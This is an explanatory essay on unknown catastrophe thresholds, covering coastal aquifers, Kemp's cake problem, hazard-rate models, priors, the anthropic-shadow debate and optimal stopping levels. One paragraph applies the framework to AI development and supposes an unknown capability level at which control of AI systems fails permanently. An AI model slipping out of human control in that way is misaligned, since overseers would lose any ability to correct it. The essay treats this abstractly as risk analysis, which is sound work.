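# Unknown catastrophe thresholds and learning by approaching them

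## What is an unknown catastrophe threshold, and how can anyone learn where it is?

An unknown catastrophe threshold is a level of some quantity, not known in advance, beyond which an irreversible disaster follows. Coastal groundwater is one of the cases economists have worked out most fully. Under a coastal plain, fresh groundwater presses outward and holds back the sea. Pumping lowers the water table and weakens this pressure. If the table falls far enough, seawater enters the aquifer, the layer of sand or rock that the wells draw on. Jasechko, Perrone and colleagues (2020), in *Groundwater level observations in 250,000 coastal US wells*, put the limit for drinking at just 2 to 3 percent seawater. They describe the damage as almost irreversible on human timescales, because the salt water occupies small pores that can take decades or centuries to flush.

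Many coasts are moving towards this danger. A study led by the data scientist Annika Nolte, described in Mongabay's *Risk of saltwater intrusion into coastal groundwater spans the globe* (2026), found groundwater falling significantly over years at more than 10 percent of monitored coastal sites. Jasechko and colleagues found that most well levels were already below sea level along more than 15 percent of the coastline of the contiguous United States. They add that this shows only that seawater could come in. Whether it does depends on the rock, how well the aquifer connects to the sea, and many other hidden conditions. So a water manager may know that the water table is low and still not know how much lower it can safely go.

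Yacov Tsur and Amos Zemel model this predicament in *Endangered aquifers* (2002), and the parts of their model recur in every other case. The *stock* is the quantity whose growth brings both benefit and danger. Here, it is the amount of water that pumping has removed and rain has not replaced. Tsur and Zemel instead count the water still in the ground, so the danger in their equations comes from a declining quantity. Counting the water removed gives the same model and makes it easier to compare with global warming, where the danger comes from a rising quantity. The *threshold* is the level of the stock that triggers the disaster. It is fixed, but the manager does not know where it is. The *record level* is the most dangerous level the stock has reached so far, which for an aquifer is the lowest its water table has ever been. The disaster is *irreversible*, meaning that it permanently ends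 the aquifer's usefulness. A reversible disaster would be expensive to clean up, but pumping could then continue.

Two further terms describe what the manager believes. The *prior* is the probability distribution that the manager holds over the threshold's location before any exploration. Write Q for the stock and F(Q) for the prior probability that the threshold lies at Q or below, with f(Q) for the density of that probability at Q. The *hazard* is then the probability of disaster in the next small step, given that none has happened so far:

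λ(Q) = f(Q) / (1 − F(Q))

The numerator is the chance that the threshold sits just here. The denominator is the chance that it had not come earlier.

Tsur and Zemel prove that if the manager knows the threshold, the best plan never triggers the disaster. If the threshold affects the plan at all, pumping lowers the water table towards it and no further. The size of the damage doesn't affect this plan, because the damage never happens. The manager has to weigh how bad the disaster would be only when the threshold is unknown, because any further drawdown might then cause it.

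Seawater often enters real aquifers gradually. In California's Salinas Valley, decades of heavy pumping have drawn it several kilometres inland, slowly enough that people can track it from well to well. Around Los Angeles, injection wells have raised the water pressure near the coast again. Tsur and Zemel accept that where intrusion is gradual and managers can monitor it, they can avoid the damage by pumping less. Their model covers aquifers where seawater breaks in abruptly once the water table falls below some level. Hydrologists would have to determine how common such aquifers are, but the model does not depend on it.

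### What a safe history shows

Suppose the water table has never stood more than four metres below its natural level, and the wells still run fresh. If the threshold is fixed and crossing it causes disaster at once, the threshold cannot lie within those four metres. The manager can therefore let the table recover and lower it to four metres again, repeatedly, without risk. Whether the wells' record so far should make the fifth metre look safer or more dangerous than it did at the outset depends on the prior. Another twenty years of pumping at four metres would add no information. The manager can learn more only by lowering the table further, which is also the only way to cause the disaster.

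The evidence is therefore one-sided. Each safe step rules out a threshold in the range already covered but doesn't show how far ahead it lies. Only the disaster itself would reveal the exact location, and by then, as Tsur and Zemel point out, changing policy is no longer of any use. An engineer can find out what load a beam will bear by testing beams until one breaks, then build with the others, but the manager of an aquifer has only one aquifer, and people depend on it.

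A manager who stops short of the true threshold never finds out that the policy was safe either. One who stopped a few centimetres above the threshold and one who had fifty metres to spare would have the same records, showing fresh water every year. A clean history is therefore weak evidence of good judgement, though it is good evidence that the levels already visited are harmless.

This also limits how much learning can help the manager. Tsur and Zemel show that in their model, the best plan made at the start never needs revising before the disaster, because until then the manager learns only that nothing has happened yet, and the plan already allows for that. The result holds because the model includes no other evidence. A manager who could also detect a first trace of salt would have new information to act on.

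### Kemp's cake

The formal study of such problems began with a different worry, that a resource would run out. In 1976 the economist Murray Kemp asked how one should eat a cake of unknown size, where the cake stands for a mineral deposit. *Extracting Several Resource Deposits of Unknown Size* (Kemp and Long, 2007) explains that geological history has fixed the deposit's size, but the owner doesn't know what it is. Eating gives pleasure, though each additional bite gives less, and eventually the cake runs out.

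Kumar (2005), in *How to eat a cake of unknown size*, gives the problem in a compact form. Let q(t) be the rate of eating at time t, and Q(t) the total eaten by then. The cake runs out when Q(t) equals its unknown size, so the probability that some is left at time t is 1 − F(Q(t)). The owner chooses a schedule of eating to maximise

∫ e^(−δt) · u(q(t)) · [1 − F(Q(t))] dt

Here u(q) is the pleasure of eating at rate q, and the factor e^(−δt) discounts later pleasures against earlier ones at the rate δ. The bracket multiplies the pleasure planned for each moment by the chance that there will still be cake at that moment, which depends on everything eaten up to then. This turns a gamble over an unknown quantity into an ordinary planning problem without randomness, in which each slice has the added disadvantage of lowering the odds of all the later ones. Economists have used the same method,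 with additions, for aquifers and the climate.

An impatient owner of a cake of known size eats less and less over time. Kemp found that this need not hold when the size is unknown, and later work traced this to the hazard. Kumar shows that if the hazard rises as the cake is eaten, so that the end looks closer and closer, the owner eventually eats more slowly. If the hazard falls permanently, which can happen only when the prior sets no upper limit on the cake's size, the owner eventually eats faster. With an exponential prior, the hazard is constant and the best rate of eating never changes.

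The owner of the cake gains nothing by stopping early, because an owner who stops eating gets no more pleasure than one who has run out. An aquifer refills, so a manager who pumps only what the rain puts back can hold the water table where it is and have a steady supply for ever. Tsur and Zemel (1994), in *Uncertainty and Irreversibility in Groundwater Resource Management*, name Kemp among their forerunners and add this recharge to the problem. In their version, disaster can strike only when the water falls below the lowest level ever recorded. Stopping now has value, and the manager has to decide how far to draw the water down before stopping. *Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014) later posed a similar problem for a climate policymaker, who learns more each period about where a temperature threshold lies.

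### Ignorance and real randomness

All of this assumes that the threshold doesn't move. Tsur and Zemel (2012), in *Dynamic and stochastic analysis of environmental and natural resources*, distinguish two reasons why a manager may be unsure when disaster will come. The first is ignorance, where the threshold has a definite, non-random location that the manager doesn't know. The second is randomness in the world. Their example is a disease that pollution makes possible but that breaks out only in certain weather. More pollution makes an outbreak more likely, but no level of pollution determines whether one will happen in a given summer.

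The important distinction here is whether the random draw happens once, before anyone starts pumping, or again at every moment. One could object that weather, too, is only something people are ignorant of, but that matters little for this distinction.

The difference leads to two families of model. An *unknown-threshold model* describes ignorance of where the threshold is, so risk arises only when the stock passes its record level. The chance of disaster per year is the hazard per metre multiplied by the speed at which the table sinks to new depths. If the hazard is 10 percent per metre and the table sinks 20 centimetres a year, the risk is about 2 percent a year. Once the sinking stops, the risk is zero and remains so as long as the table stays at or above its lowest recorded level.

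In a *hazard-rate model*, which describes randomness, disaster may strike at any moment, with a probability that depends on the current stock. If that probability is h(Q) per year, the chance of getting through to time t is

exp( −∫ h(Q(s)) ds ), with the integral running from 0 to t.

This expression does not include the speed at which the stock changes. If the risk is again 2 percent a year at the present depth, a manager who stops the sinking and holds the water table steady has a little over one chance in three of getting through the next fifty years without a catastrophe. Under the unknown-threshold model, the manager would be safe. While the water table was still sinking, the two models gave the same risk for the year, so an observer who looked only at that year's risk could not have told them apart.

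Standing still is safe in the first case because a level that was harmless once stays harmless. Tsur and Zemel note that with real randomness, a level that was safe before can still bring disaster later, when conditions may be less favourable. Both ideas go back to the 1970s. Cropper's *Regulating Activities with Catastrophic Environmental Effects* (1976) analysed two sorts of catastrophe: radioactive pollution from a nuclear plant, and the accidental exhaustion of a resource that has no substitute. The exhaustion problem is close to Kemp's cake. In the pollution model, the catastrophe may happen whether pollution is rising, falling or constant.

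Choosing the wrong family can reverse the advice. Tsur and Zemel find that an unknown threshold never justifies pumping more than one would without the threat, and often justifies pumping less. But if an irreversible disaster may come at random, with a probability that pumping does not affect, the best plan is to pump faster, because the water may soon be worthless. If pumping raises the probability, the best plan may be to pump faster, to use the water before a disaster, or slower, to make a disaster less likely.

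In *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, the economists Liski and Salanié (2026) write that the hazard-rate approach assumes the catastrophe will happen sooner or later and nobody learns anything from the past, whereas the unknown-threshold approach assumes the planner is certain that every step so far was safe. This slightly overstates the inevitability of catastrophe in the hazard-rate approach, since a model could include a stock so low that its hazard is zero, and a planner who stayed there would escape. But they are right that both assumptions are extreme and that neither suits a disaster that becomes apparent only some time after it is triggered.

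The aquifer does not fit neatly into one family either. The layout of the rock is fixed but unknown, which is ignorance. But rain varies from year to year, and a rising sea reduces the outward pressure of the fresh water, so a water table that kept the salt out in a wet decade may fail to do so in a dry one. Because the threshold moves in this way, the record level is a weaker guarantee of safety than it was. An unknown-threshold model describes such a place well only over periods in which those outside conditions change little.

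People have begun to ask the same questions about artificial intelligence because the situation is similar. Developers raise the capability of their systems in steps, and each step brings immediate benefits in products and research. If there is a level of capability at which control fails permanently, nobody knows where it is. A cost-benefit model that chooses one level once and for all weighs the whole benefit against a single probability of catastrophe. It therefore omits what developers learn along the way, such as that the levels already reached did no visible harm, and perhaps that something nearly went wrong. The value of that knowledge depends on which family of models applies. If capability has a fixed threshold, like the drawdown of an aquifer, a pause at the present level removes the danger for as long as the pause lasts. If it is more like a reactor that may fail on any day it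 runs, a pause only keeps the danger from growing.

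## Does surviving each step make the next one look safer?

The answer depends on where the planner thought the threshold might be before setting out. Two planners can come through the same steps unharmed, and one can rightly conclude that the next step is safer than the last while the other rightly concludes that it is more dangerous. To see why, take a threshold that is fixed and that causes disaster as soon as the stock crosses it. (A disaster that takes years to appear needs a different calculation, because the planner can't be sure that the earlier steps were safe.)

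### What a safe step does to the prior

Suppose the planner has safely raised the stock to a record level Q. Every threshold location up to Q now has probability zero. Those locations held a share F(Q) of the planner's belief, and the locations beyond Q held the rest, 1 − F(Q). The probabilities must again add up to one, so the planner divides everything that remains by 1 − F(Q). This update is *truncation*. At any level x beyond Q, the new density is

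f(x) / (1 − F(Q))

Reaching Q safely raises the probability of every threshold location beyond Q by the same factor. A planner who thought a threshold near 50 was twice as likely as one near 90 still thinks so after reaching 40 safely. This follows from Bayes' rule, because a threshold anywhere beyond Q would have made a safe history certain, so that history is no evidence for one location ahead over another.

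The risk of a further step of size s is the share of the remaining belief that lies within the step:

[F(Q + s) − F(Q)] / [1 − F(Q)]

For a very small step, this is s times the hazard, f(Q) / (1 − F(Q)). The denominator can only shrink as the stock rises, which pushes the hazard up. The hazard falls only if the percentage drop in the density f per unit of advance exceeds the hazard. So a planner who initially thought each stretch at least as likely to contain the threshold as the one before must regard each step as riskier than the last.

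Cutting the advance into smaller steps does not by itself make it safer. If the prior spreads the threshold evenly between 0 and 100, going safely to 40 and then on to 80 carries a two-in-three risk of crossing it on the second stretch, whether the planner covers that stretch in one leap or in eight steps of 5. Small steps help only if the planner might see a reason to stop before disaster occurs.

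### Three priors

Take a step of 5 units, once from a record level of 40 and once from 80.

| Prior over the threshold | Chance it lies beyond Q | Hazard at Q | Risk from 40 to 45 | Risk from 80 to 85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 100 | 1 − Q/100 | 1/(100 − Q) | 8.3% | 25% |
| Exponential with mean 50 | e^(−Q/50) | 1/50 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Pareto with shape 1, starting at 10 | 10/Q | 1/Q | 11.1% | 5.9% |

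Under the uniform prior, the planner is certain that the threshold lies before 100 and considers every location equally likely. If the planner reaches 40 without crossing the threshold, 60 units remain, so the next step of 5 has a 1 in 12 chance of crossing it. At 80, only 20 units remain and the chance is 1 in 4. At 95, the next step is certain to end in disaster. *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2012) uses a uniform prior over temperature thresholds, so each further degree of warming in its model is more dangerous than the one before.

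The exponential prior has no such upper limit. However far the planner has gone without crossing the threshold, it is on average another 50 units ahead. Survival rules out the range already covered but doesn't change the probability distribution of the remaining distance.

The Pareto prior has a long tail, which gives substantial probability to thresholds many times the present level. With shape 1, a planner at any level gives even odds that the threshold is more than double that level, so a planner at 40 gives even odds that it lies beyond 80, and a planner at 80 that it lies beyond 160. A step of 5 units is an eighth of the distance covered at 40 and a sixteenth at 80, and the risk falls accordingly. Writers on technology call this pattern the Lindy effect, the tendency of things that have lasted a long time to last a long time more. The blog post *The Lindy effect* (2012) shows that for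 a Pareto distribution with a shape c above 1, the expected lifetime of something that has survived to age k is ck/(c − 1), which grows in proportion to k.

Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that the effect arises even when the hazard is constant or increasing, provided that people are unsure how large the hazard is. Ord is writing about lifetimes, but the mathematics is the same with units of stock in place of years. Suppose a planner is sure that the hazard is constant, and thinks it equally likely that the average distance to the threshold is 20 units or 200. The planner's estimated risk for a step of 5 units is then 12.3 percent at the start, 5.3 percent after 40 units without harm and 3.0 percent after 80. The risk of each step stays the same under either hypothesis, but the estimate falls because a planner who has come through 80 units unharmed is probably not facing the high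 hazard.

### If there may be no threshold

The hazard could be as low as zero, because in many real problems nobody knows whether a threshold exists. Lemoine and Traeger point out that a planner can express this doubt without a new kind of model. The probability that the threshold lies at a level no policy would reach serves as the probability that there is no threshold.

Suppose the planner starts with a 50 percent belief that no threshold exists and spreads the other 50 percent evenly over thresholds from 0 to 100. The planner is certain to reach 40 safely if there is no threshold, and has a 60 percent chance if there is one. Reaching 40 safely therefore raises the belief that there is no threshold to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3), or 62.5 percent. Reaching 80 safely raises it to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or 83 percent. The planner has good reason to feel reassured about the project as a whole.

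The next step is nevertheless more dangerous. Each 5-unit stretch held 2.5 percent of the original belief. Truncation at 40 leaves 80 percent of that belief, so the risk of the next step is 3.1 percent (2.5/80). Truncation at 80 leaves 60 percent, so the risk is 4.2 percent (2.5/60).

The total risk ahead can fall while the risk of the next step rises. At 40, the threshold could lie in any of the twelve remaining stretches, with a combined risk of 37.5 percent. At 80, only four stretches remain, with a combined risk of 16.7 percent. The total risk of going all the way to 100 has more than halved, but the remaining distance has shrunk to a third, so each step is riskier. Someone who argues that past fears of a threshold came to nothing, and that there is probably none, may be right to grow more confident with every safe step, but that doesn't make the next step safer than the last. For a planner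 deciding only whether to take the next step from 80, the relevant figure is 4.2 percent.

The pattern depends on the prior here too. If an exponential distribution with mean 50 replaces the uniform part, and the chance of no threshold stays at 50 percent, the probability of no threshold at 80 is again 83 percent, but the risk of the next step is only 1.6 percent, down from 3.0 percent at 40. Two planners can therefore agree almost exactly on the probability that there is no threshold, yet differ by more than a factor of two on the risk of the next step and disagree about whether that risk is rising or falling.

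### Choosing a prior without past cases

An aquifer manager can study other coasts where seawater has entered the groundwater, but there is no such sample for a threshold that nobody has crossed. Lemoine and Traeger write that there are no records of a recent crossing of a climate threshold and that abrupt changes are hard to forecast, so their probabilities are less certain than those for ordinary weather variation.

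One response to not knowing the threshold is to treat every possible value as equally likely. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) does this for a related question, taking every value of the fraction of civilisations that survive for a long time as equally likely, on the ground that there is little quantitative information about the threats they face. But the result depends on the scale used. Warming rises roughly with the logarithm of the carbon dioxide concentration, so a planner who thinks equal steps in temperature are equally likely to contain the threshold cannot think the same of equal steps in concentration. Another planner could start from concentration instead. Both can claim to have assumed nothing, yet they will assign different risks to the same policy.

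Another way to express ignorance is to treat each order of magnitude as equally likely, so that the threshold is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), which estimates how long alien technology might remain detectable, describes this log-uniform distribution as a claim of complete ignorance about even the order of magnitude. But the distribution needs an upper limit, which the planner can hardly have measured, and the choice of limit can determine whether the risk rises or falls with each step. If the distribution runs from 1 to 100, the risk from a 5-unit step rises from 12.9 percent at 40 to 27.2 percent at 80. If it runs from 1 to 10,000, the risk falls from 2.1 percent to 1.3 percent between the same two points.

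The astrophysicist Richard Gott proposed a rule for predicting how long a thing will last from its present age alone, and it gives the same probabilities as the Pareto prior with shape 1. In 1993, when the journal *Nature* was 123 years old, the rule gave 95 percent confidence that the journal would last between 3.15 and 4,800 more years. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* objects that such a forecast succeeds only because the range is so wide, and that the rule gives far too much probability to very long futures. If a process has known time scales, the prior should include them. For a stock at 40, the rule would give 95 percent confidence that the threshold is between 41 and 1,600, a range too wide to help much in deciding whether to go to 45.

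The remaining option is to build the prior from what people know about how the disaster would happen. *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* takes this approach to the lifetime of humanity, arguing that a sensible distribution is neither smooth nor steadily falling because there is some chance of extinction fairly soon. A threshold prior built this way would probably also have lumps, at levels where a particular mechanism might start to operate. The risk per step would then rise as the stock approached a lump and drop once it was past. This approach seems the most defensible, but it depends on understanding the mechanisms, which may be as poorly understood as the threshold itself.

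A record of safe steps does not by itself determine how risky the next step is. Suppose three planners start with the same beliefs about every level up to 40, and each gives a 60 percent chance to a threshold above 40. The first spreads that 60 percent evenly between 40 and 100, the second spreads it evenly between 40 and 50, and the third puts it all above 90. Once they have reached 40 safely, the step to 45 carries a risk of 8.3 percent by the first planner's beliefs, 50 percent by the second's, and zero by the third's. All three gave the same probability to reaching 40 safely, so having done so gives no reason to prefer one planner's beliefs over another's.

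Surviving a step can help a planner choose between priors that disagree about the levels already covered, but the prior it favours may make the next step look more dangerous. The probability of reaching 80 safely was 20 percent under the uniform prior in the table and 12.5 percent under the Pareto prior. A planner who gave the two priors equal weight at the start should now favour the uniform one by 1.6 to 1, even though the next step is about four times as dangerous under it. The Pareto prior loses weight because it gave a higher probability to a threshold below 80. Its forecast for levels beyond 80 is still untested.

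### Do survivors see a biased record?

The reasoning so far treats survival as evidence, which is open to objection when the disaster would leave nobody alive to examine the record. The manager of a ruined aquifer can still read the logbook, but nobody could look back on human extinction. Everyone who looks back will therefore find a history without one, however dangerous that history was.

In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) develop the objection for natural hazards such as asteroid impacts and giant volcanic eruptions. In their example, an eruption large enough to threaten humanity has a 50 percent chance of happening in a million years, and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving it. Half of all possible histories then contain no eruption, and another 5 percent contain an eruption with survivors. Among the histories with people still in them, only one in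 eleven includes an eruption, so the true chance is 5.5 times the frequency that survivors see. As the chance of surviving an eruption falls towards zero, this factor grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should place no confidence in the historical record for events that would certainly kill everyone.

In a well-known argument for the safety of particle colliders, the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees reasoned that cosmic rays have struck the Earth and Moon for some 4.5 billion years, at higher energies than any laboratory can produce, without destroying them. Ćirković and colleagues reply that nobody could have observed any other outcome.

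If they are right, the objection would matter for thresholds too. The planner who began with a 50 percent belief that there is no threshold has now reached 80. If survival is no evidence about whether a threshold exists, that belief is still 50 percent. The risk of the next step is then half of 25 percent, or 12.5 percent, which is three times the figure from ordinary truncation.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the objection leaves out the evidence from survival itself. Survivors of a dangerous world see fewer eruptions than the real rate would suggest, but long survival is unlikely in such a world, so it is evidence that the world is not very dangerous. Thomas shows that these two effects cancel, and that people should estimate the rate from the observed frequency, as they would estimate a coin's chance of heads from its flips.

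Suppose humanity has survived eleven periods and finds traces of one eruption, that nine in ten eruptions are fatal to humanity, and that the true chance of an eruption in each period is either one in two or one in eleven. Surviving all eleven periods is about 280 times as likely at the lower chance. Given survival, finding traces of exactly one eruption is about four times as likely at the higher chance, which is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. Survival and the single eruption together favour the lower chance by about 72 to 1. Getting one head in eleven coin tosses would favour a one-in-eleven chance of heads over a one-in-two chance by exactly the same ratio.

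Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth from a planet where life faces no risk of extinction, and who would still be there if an eruption had wiped out humanity. The Martian can treat humanity's survival as evidence that such eruptions are rare. A human with the same geological records knows the same facts about the Earth, and differs only in knowing "I am the human", which has no bearing on volcanoes. The human can therefore draw the same conclusion, even though humans could not have observed their own extinction.

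The essay *Against Anthropic Shadow* reaches the same conclusion through a bet. A player picks one of two guns at random for Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. The player survives the first round and must play again with either gun. If survival were no evidence about which gun the player picked, the player should be indifferent between them. Yet a policy of keeping the same gun gives about a 50 percent chance of surviving both rounds, while switching gives about one in 1,000. A commenter on the essay argued that survivors should use only probabilities conditional on being alive, but later withdrew the argument.

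Thomas finds one way to rescue the objection, but it requires a very large number of inhabited planets, and people must reason as if they were a random sample from only those observers who live at the same point in their planet's history. That choice of comparison group is hard to justify or even to define. Thomas's case also assumes that people should match their beliefs to known chances even when the outcome affects how many people will exist, which is false under some theories of how to reason about one's own place in the world. Still, the replies seem clearly stronger than the objection, and the roulette example is difficult to answer for anyone who wants to use probabilities to make decisions.

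However, surviving earlier periods does not make untested levels look safer. Thomas's eruptions have the same chance of occurring in every period, so past periods are a fair guide to future ones. But when a stock passes its record level, no earlier period has tested the new conditions.

A fixed threshold also allows a more direct reply. Survival in the volcano example is partly luck, whereas a fixed threshold makes a safe advance to 80 either certain or impossible, depending on its location. Even those who accept the objection have to discard the locations that make it impossible. The locations between 80 and 100 began with a combined probability of 10 percent and "no threshold" with 50 percent, and the planner's record was certain under all of them. To keep "no threshold" at 50 percent, the planner would have to multiply the probability of the remaining locations by five and leave "no threshold"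 unchanged, and nothing in the evidence justifies that difference.

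## How far should a planner go before stopping?

To decide whether to take the next step, a planner needs to know more than its risk. What the step would gain and what a disaster would destroy matter just as much. If the threshold is fixed and crossing it causes disaster at once, the comparison is simple. The planner should keep raising the stock as long as one more unit brings more than the hazard multiplied by the loss, and should stop where the two are equal:

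ν(Q) = λ(Q) · D(Q)

Here ν(Q) is the net gain, ignoring the danger, from raising the stock by one unit at Q and then holding it there. The hazard is λ(Q), and the loss, D(Q), is the value of staying at Q forever minus the value of what remains after a disaster. The level that satisfies the condition is the *stopping level*. Tsur and Zemel derived it for aquifers in the 1990s, and Liski and Salanié later gave a more general proof, which assumes that the hazard never falls as the stock rises.

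### A worked example

Liski and Salanié describe a consumer who would lose a steady income in a disaster. If the income is 1 a year forever and the discount rate is 5 percent, the loss is worth 1/0.05, or 20. Each extra unit of stock brings a single payment of 0.5. The prior for the threshold is uniform from 0 to 100, so the hazard at a stock of Q is 1/(100 − Q). The planner should stop where the payment of 0.5 equals the expected loss from one more unit, 20/(100 − Q), which is at Q = 60.

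A planner who has safely reached 50 should therefore go on to 60. The threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in the remaining 50 units, so advancing ten more units carries a 20 percent risk of disaster.

The planner gains little by taking this risk. If the planner covers the ten units quickly, the expected payments come to 4.5, slightly less than the full 5 because a disaster may cut them short. The income has an 80 percent chance of surviving, which makes its expected value 16. The total is 20.5, compared with 20 for staying at 50. The planner therefore accepts a one-in-five chance of losing the income for an expected improvement of 2.5 percent. Stopping at 55 would halve the risk and keep three quarters of the improvement. Near the stopping level, the gain from each unit barely exceeds the expected loss, so a planner who is unsure of the prior or the size of the loss gives up little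 by stopping early.

If the loss is ten times larger, the first unit beyond 50 has an expected loss of 4, eight times its benefit, so the planner stays at 50. A planner who had faced this loss from the start would not have left zero, because the first unit there has an expected loss of 2, which also exceeds its benefit.

The choice of prior matters as much as the loss. Under the exponential prior with mean 50, the hazard is 0.02 at every level. With a loss of 20, each unit has an expected loss of 0.4 and a gain of 0.5, so the planner never stops, and disaster is certain in the end. Under the Pareto prior with hazard 1/Q, the gain and expected loss are equal at 40. The expected loss is larger than the gain below that level but smaller above it, so 40 is not a place to stop. A planner at 30 who looked only one unit ahead would stay there. Yet a quick move from 30 to 100 has an expected value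 of about 24, against 20 for staying, despite a 70 percent chance of disaster, because the riskier early units give access to safer ones. When the hazard falls as the level rises, the planner has to compare whole paths rather than just the gain and expected loss of the next unit.

### How Tsur and Zemel solve the aquifer problem

Tsur and Zemel first leave the danger out. A manager who pumps exactly the yearly recharge, R(Q), keeps the water table still. Suppose this manager pumps one extra unit and then holds the table at its new, lower level. The extra water is worth its marginal benefit, Y′, less the cost of pumping it, C. The lower table also draws in slightly more recharge, R′ a year, which the manager can pump for ever. On the other side, all later water has to come up from a greater depth, which adds C′ · R to the yearly cost. With a discount rate of δ, the manager has no reason to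 move in either direction when

[Y′(R(Q)) − C(Q)] · (δ + R′(Q)) = C′(Q) · R(Q)

This is Tsur and Zemel's condition, rewritten in terms of water removed instead of water remaining. It determines a single level, the risk-free steady state, which a manager who faced no danger would move towards from any starting point.

The next step is to show that the best path never reverses direction. Otherwise the risk could depend on a complicated history of ups and downs. Suppose first that the manager let the water table rise past some level and later lowered it past that level again, without setting a new record low in between. Nothing would have changed, so it can't have been best to let the table rise the first time and lower it the second.

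The opposite case is harder, because the manager learns something on the way. Suppose the manager lowers the table from four metres to five, a new record, and then lets it recover past four. On the first visit to four metres, the trip to five and back seemed better than turning round at once, even though it might have caused a disaster. On the second visit, the manager knows that five metres is safe. The same trip now carries no risk, so it must be at least as attractive as before, and the manager has no reason to turn it down. A plan that makes the trip once and then refuses to repeat it is therefore inconsistent. (Ties are possible, but even then Tsur and Zemel show that at least one of the best paths never turns round.)

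A path that never turns round either stays within the record level or keeps setting new records. If it stays within the record, there is no risk, and the risk-free problem applies unchanged. If it keeps setting new records, the current stock is always the record level, so the chance of having come this far safely depends only on the current stock. The manager can then choose the rate of pumping, x(t), to maximise

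∫ e^(−δt) · [Y(x(t)) − C(Q(t)) · x(t)] · [1 − F(Q(t))] / [1 − F(Q₀)] dt

where Q₀ is the starting level. Nothing in this expression is random. Tsur and Zemel call it the *auxiliary problem*. It resembles Kemp's cake, except that the aquifer refills. Its steady state is a smaller drawdown than the risk-free one, because each further unit now carries an expected loss, equal to the hazard times the value of the steady supply that a disaster would end.

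### The interval of inaction

The manager's best policy depends on how the initial drawdown compares with two candidate levels, the auxiliary steady state and the risk-free steady state. If the drawdown is smaller than the auxiliary steady state, the manager should pump more than the recharge and approach that level, which is the stopping level. If the drawdown is larger than the risk-free steady state, the manager should let the water table recover to that level, as would be best even without the danger.

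Between the two levels, neither solution can be carried out, and the best policy is to keep the water table where it is. The risk-free solution would lower the table further, but it ignores the risk that doing so would bring. The auxiliary solution would let the table recover, but only because its formula treats a smaller drawdown as raising the chance of survival, even after the manager has run the risk of a larger one. The levels already visited are harmless, so retreating adds no safety. Tsur and Zemel call this range an equilibrium interval, and it can also be called an interval of inaction.

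In the worked example, this interval has no upper end because the planner would keep increasing the stock forever if there were no danger. Suppose instead that the payment per unit falls steadily as the stock rises, passing 0.5 at 60 and zero at 80, beyond which each extra unit is a burden. The interval of inaction then runs from 60 to 80. A planner with a safe record at 50 goes on to 60, a planner at 70 stays there, and a planner at 90 returns to 80. All three have the same prior and values, and none is making a mistake, yet they settle permanently at different levels.

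This dependence on the starting point is called hysteresis. In *Resource Exploitation, Biodiversity and Ecological Events*, Tsur and Zemel find it in ecosystems that may suddenly collapse as people use up the land or water that supports them. In *Accounting for global warming risks* (1996), they find the same interval for greenhouse gases. Within that interval, emissions should equal the rate at which nature removes the gases, so that the concentration stays constant.

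The interval can be wide. In one example with a constant hazard, which Tsur and Zemel solve completely, it covers just over 40 percent of the drawdown a manager would choose if there were no danger. Even so, with the hazard they assume, a manager who starts from a full aquifer and follows the best plan has about a 69 percent chance of eventually ruining it. The best plan accepts this much risk partly because a full aquifer takes in no recharge. The manager therefore has no steady supply to lose at first, and the first units of drawdown put almost nothing at risk.

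### Why hazard-rate models have no such interval

The interval exists only because staying at the current level is safe. In a hazard-rate model, staying there still risks catastrophe, so the problem doesn't split into a safe half and a risky half. As a result, the standard case has one best level, which the planner approaches from above or below.

The danger can also push that level in the wrong direction. Tsur and Zemel show that a chance of disaster of h(Q) a year has the same effect as adding h(Q) to the discount rate and including a term for whatever the disaster leaves behind. Suppose the disaster leaves nothing and the chance is 5 percent a year at every stock. A manager who discounts at 5 percent should then plan as if the rate were 10 percent. In the aquifer equation, δ + h replaces δ, so the higher pumping costs of later years count for less and the manager draws the water down further.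 Tsur and Zemel report that Clarke and Reed reached a similar result for pollution in 1994.

If the hazard rises with the stock, restraint also makes disaster less likely each year, so the best level may rise or fall. Liski and Salanié place Clarke and Reed in this group, along with Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener (2011).

When the threshold is unknown, the planner compares the gain from a step with the hazard times the whole loss. If disaster instead comes at a fixed yearly rate whatever the planner does, the planner can affect only the part of the loss that varies with the stock, so a fixed penalty, however large, does not change the best level.

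### Two results that surprise people

A planner who starts at zero in the worked example also aims for 60. Reaching 50 without harm, despite a 50 percent chance of disaster along the way, is no reason to raise that target or to quit because the planner has been lucky so far. When the planner asked at the start whether the 51st unit would be worth its risk, they already assumed that the first 50 were safe, since otherwise there would be no 51st unit to consider.

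The same is true of a planner who can't decide between two priors. Surviving to 50 may favour one of them, but the planner can average the two at the start, and the averaged prior's hazard at 50 already accounts for that shift. Only news from outside the record, such as a better survey of the rock or a cheaper source of water, could change the plan. A planner who wants to go further only because no catastrophe has happened yet has either made a mistake or never held the original prior.

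The chance of getting through safely depends only on the record level, not on speed, so moving from 50 to 60 carries a 20 percent risk whether it takes one year or ten. Going slowly spreads that risk over more years, but it also delays the gains. In the example, moving at an even pace over ten years gives an expected value of 20.4, compared with 20.5 for moving almost at once. A planner in this position should therefore go to 60 as fast as possible and then stop, because each unit up to 60 is worth its risk.

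Going slowly can still make sense for ordinary reasons, for instance if a second litre of water in a day is worth less than the first. And the result holds only when crossing the threshold causes disaster immediately. If the disaster comes after a delay, advancing slowly gives the planner time to notice earlier mistakes.

### More uncertainty, and a stock that moves by itself

A planner who knows less about the threshold is more cautious, but only up to a point. Suppose the loss is still 20, the constant payment is still 0.5, and the planner's best guess is that the threshold lies at 80. A planner who is certain of this does best by stopping at 80. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 70 to 90, the planner stops at 70, without entering the dangerous range. If the range is 60 to 100, the planner stops at 60.

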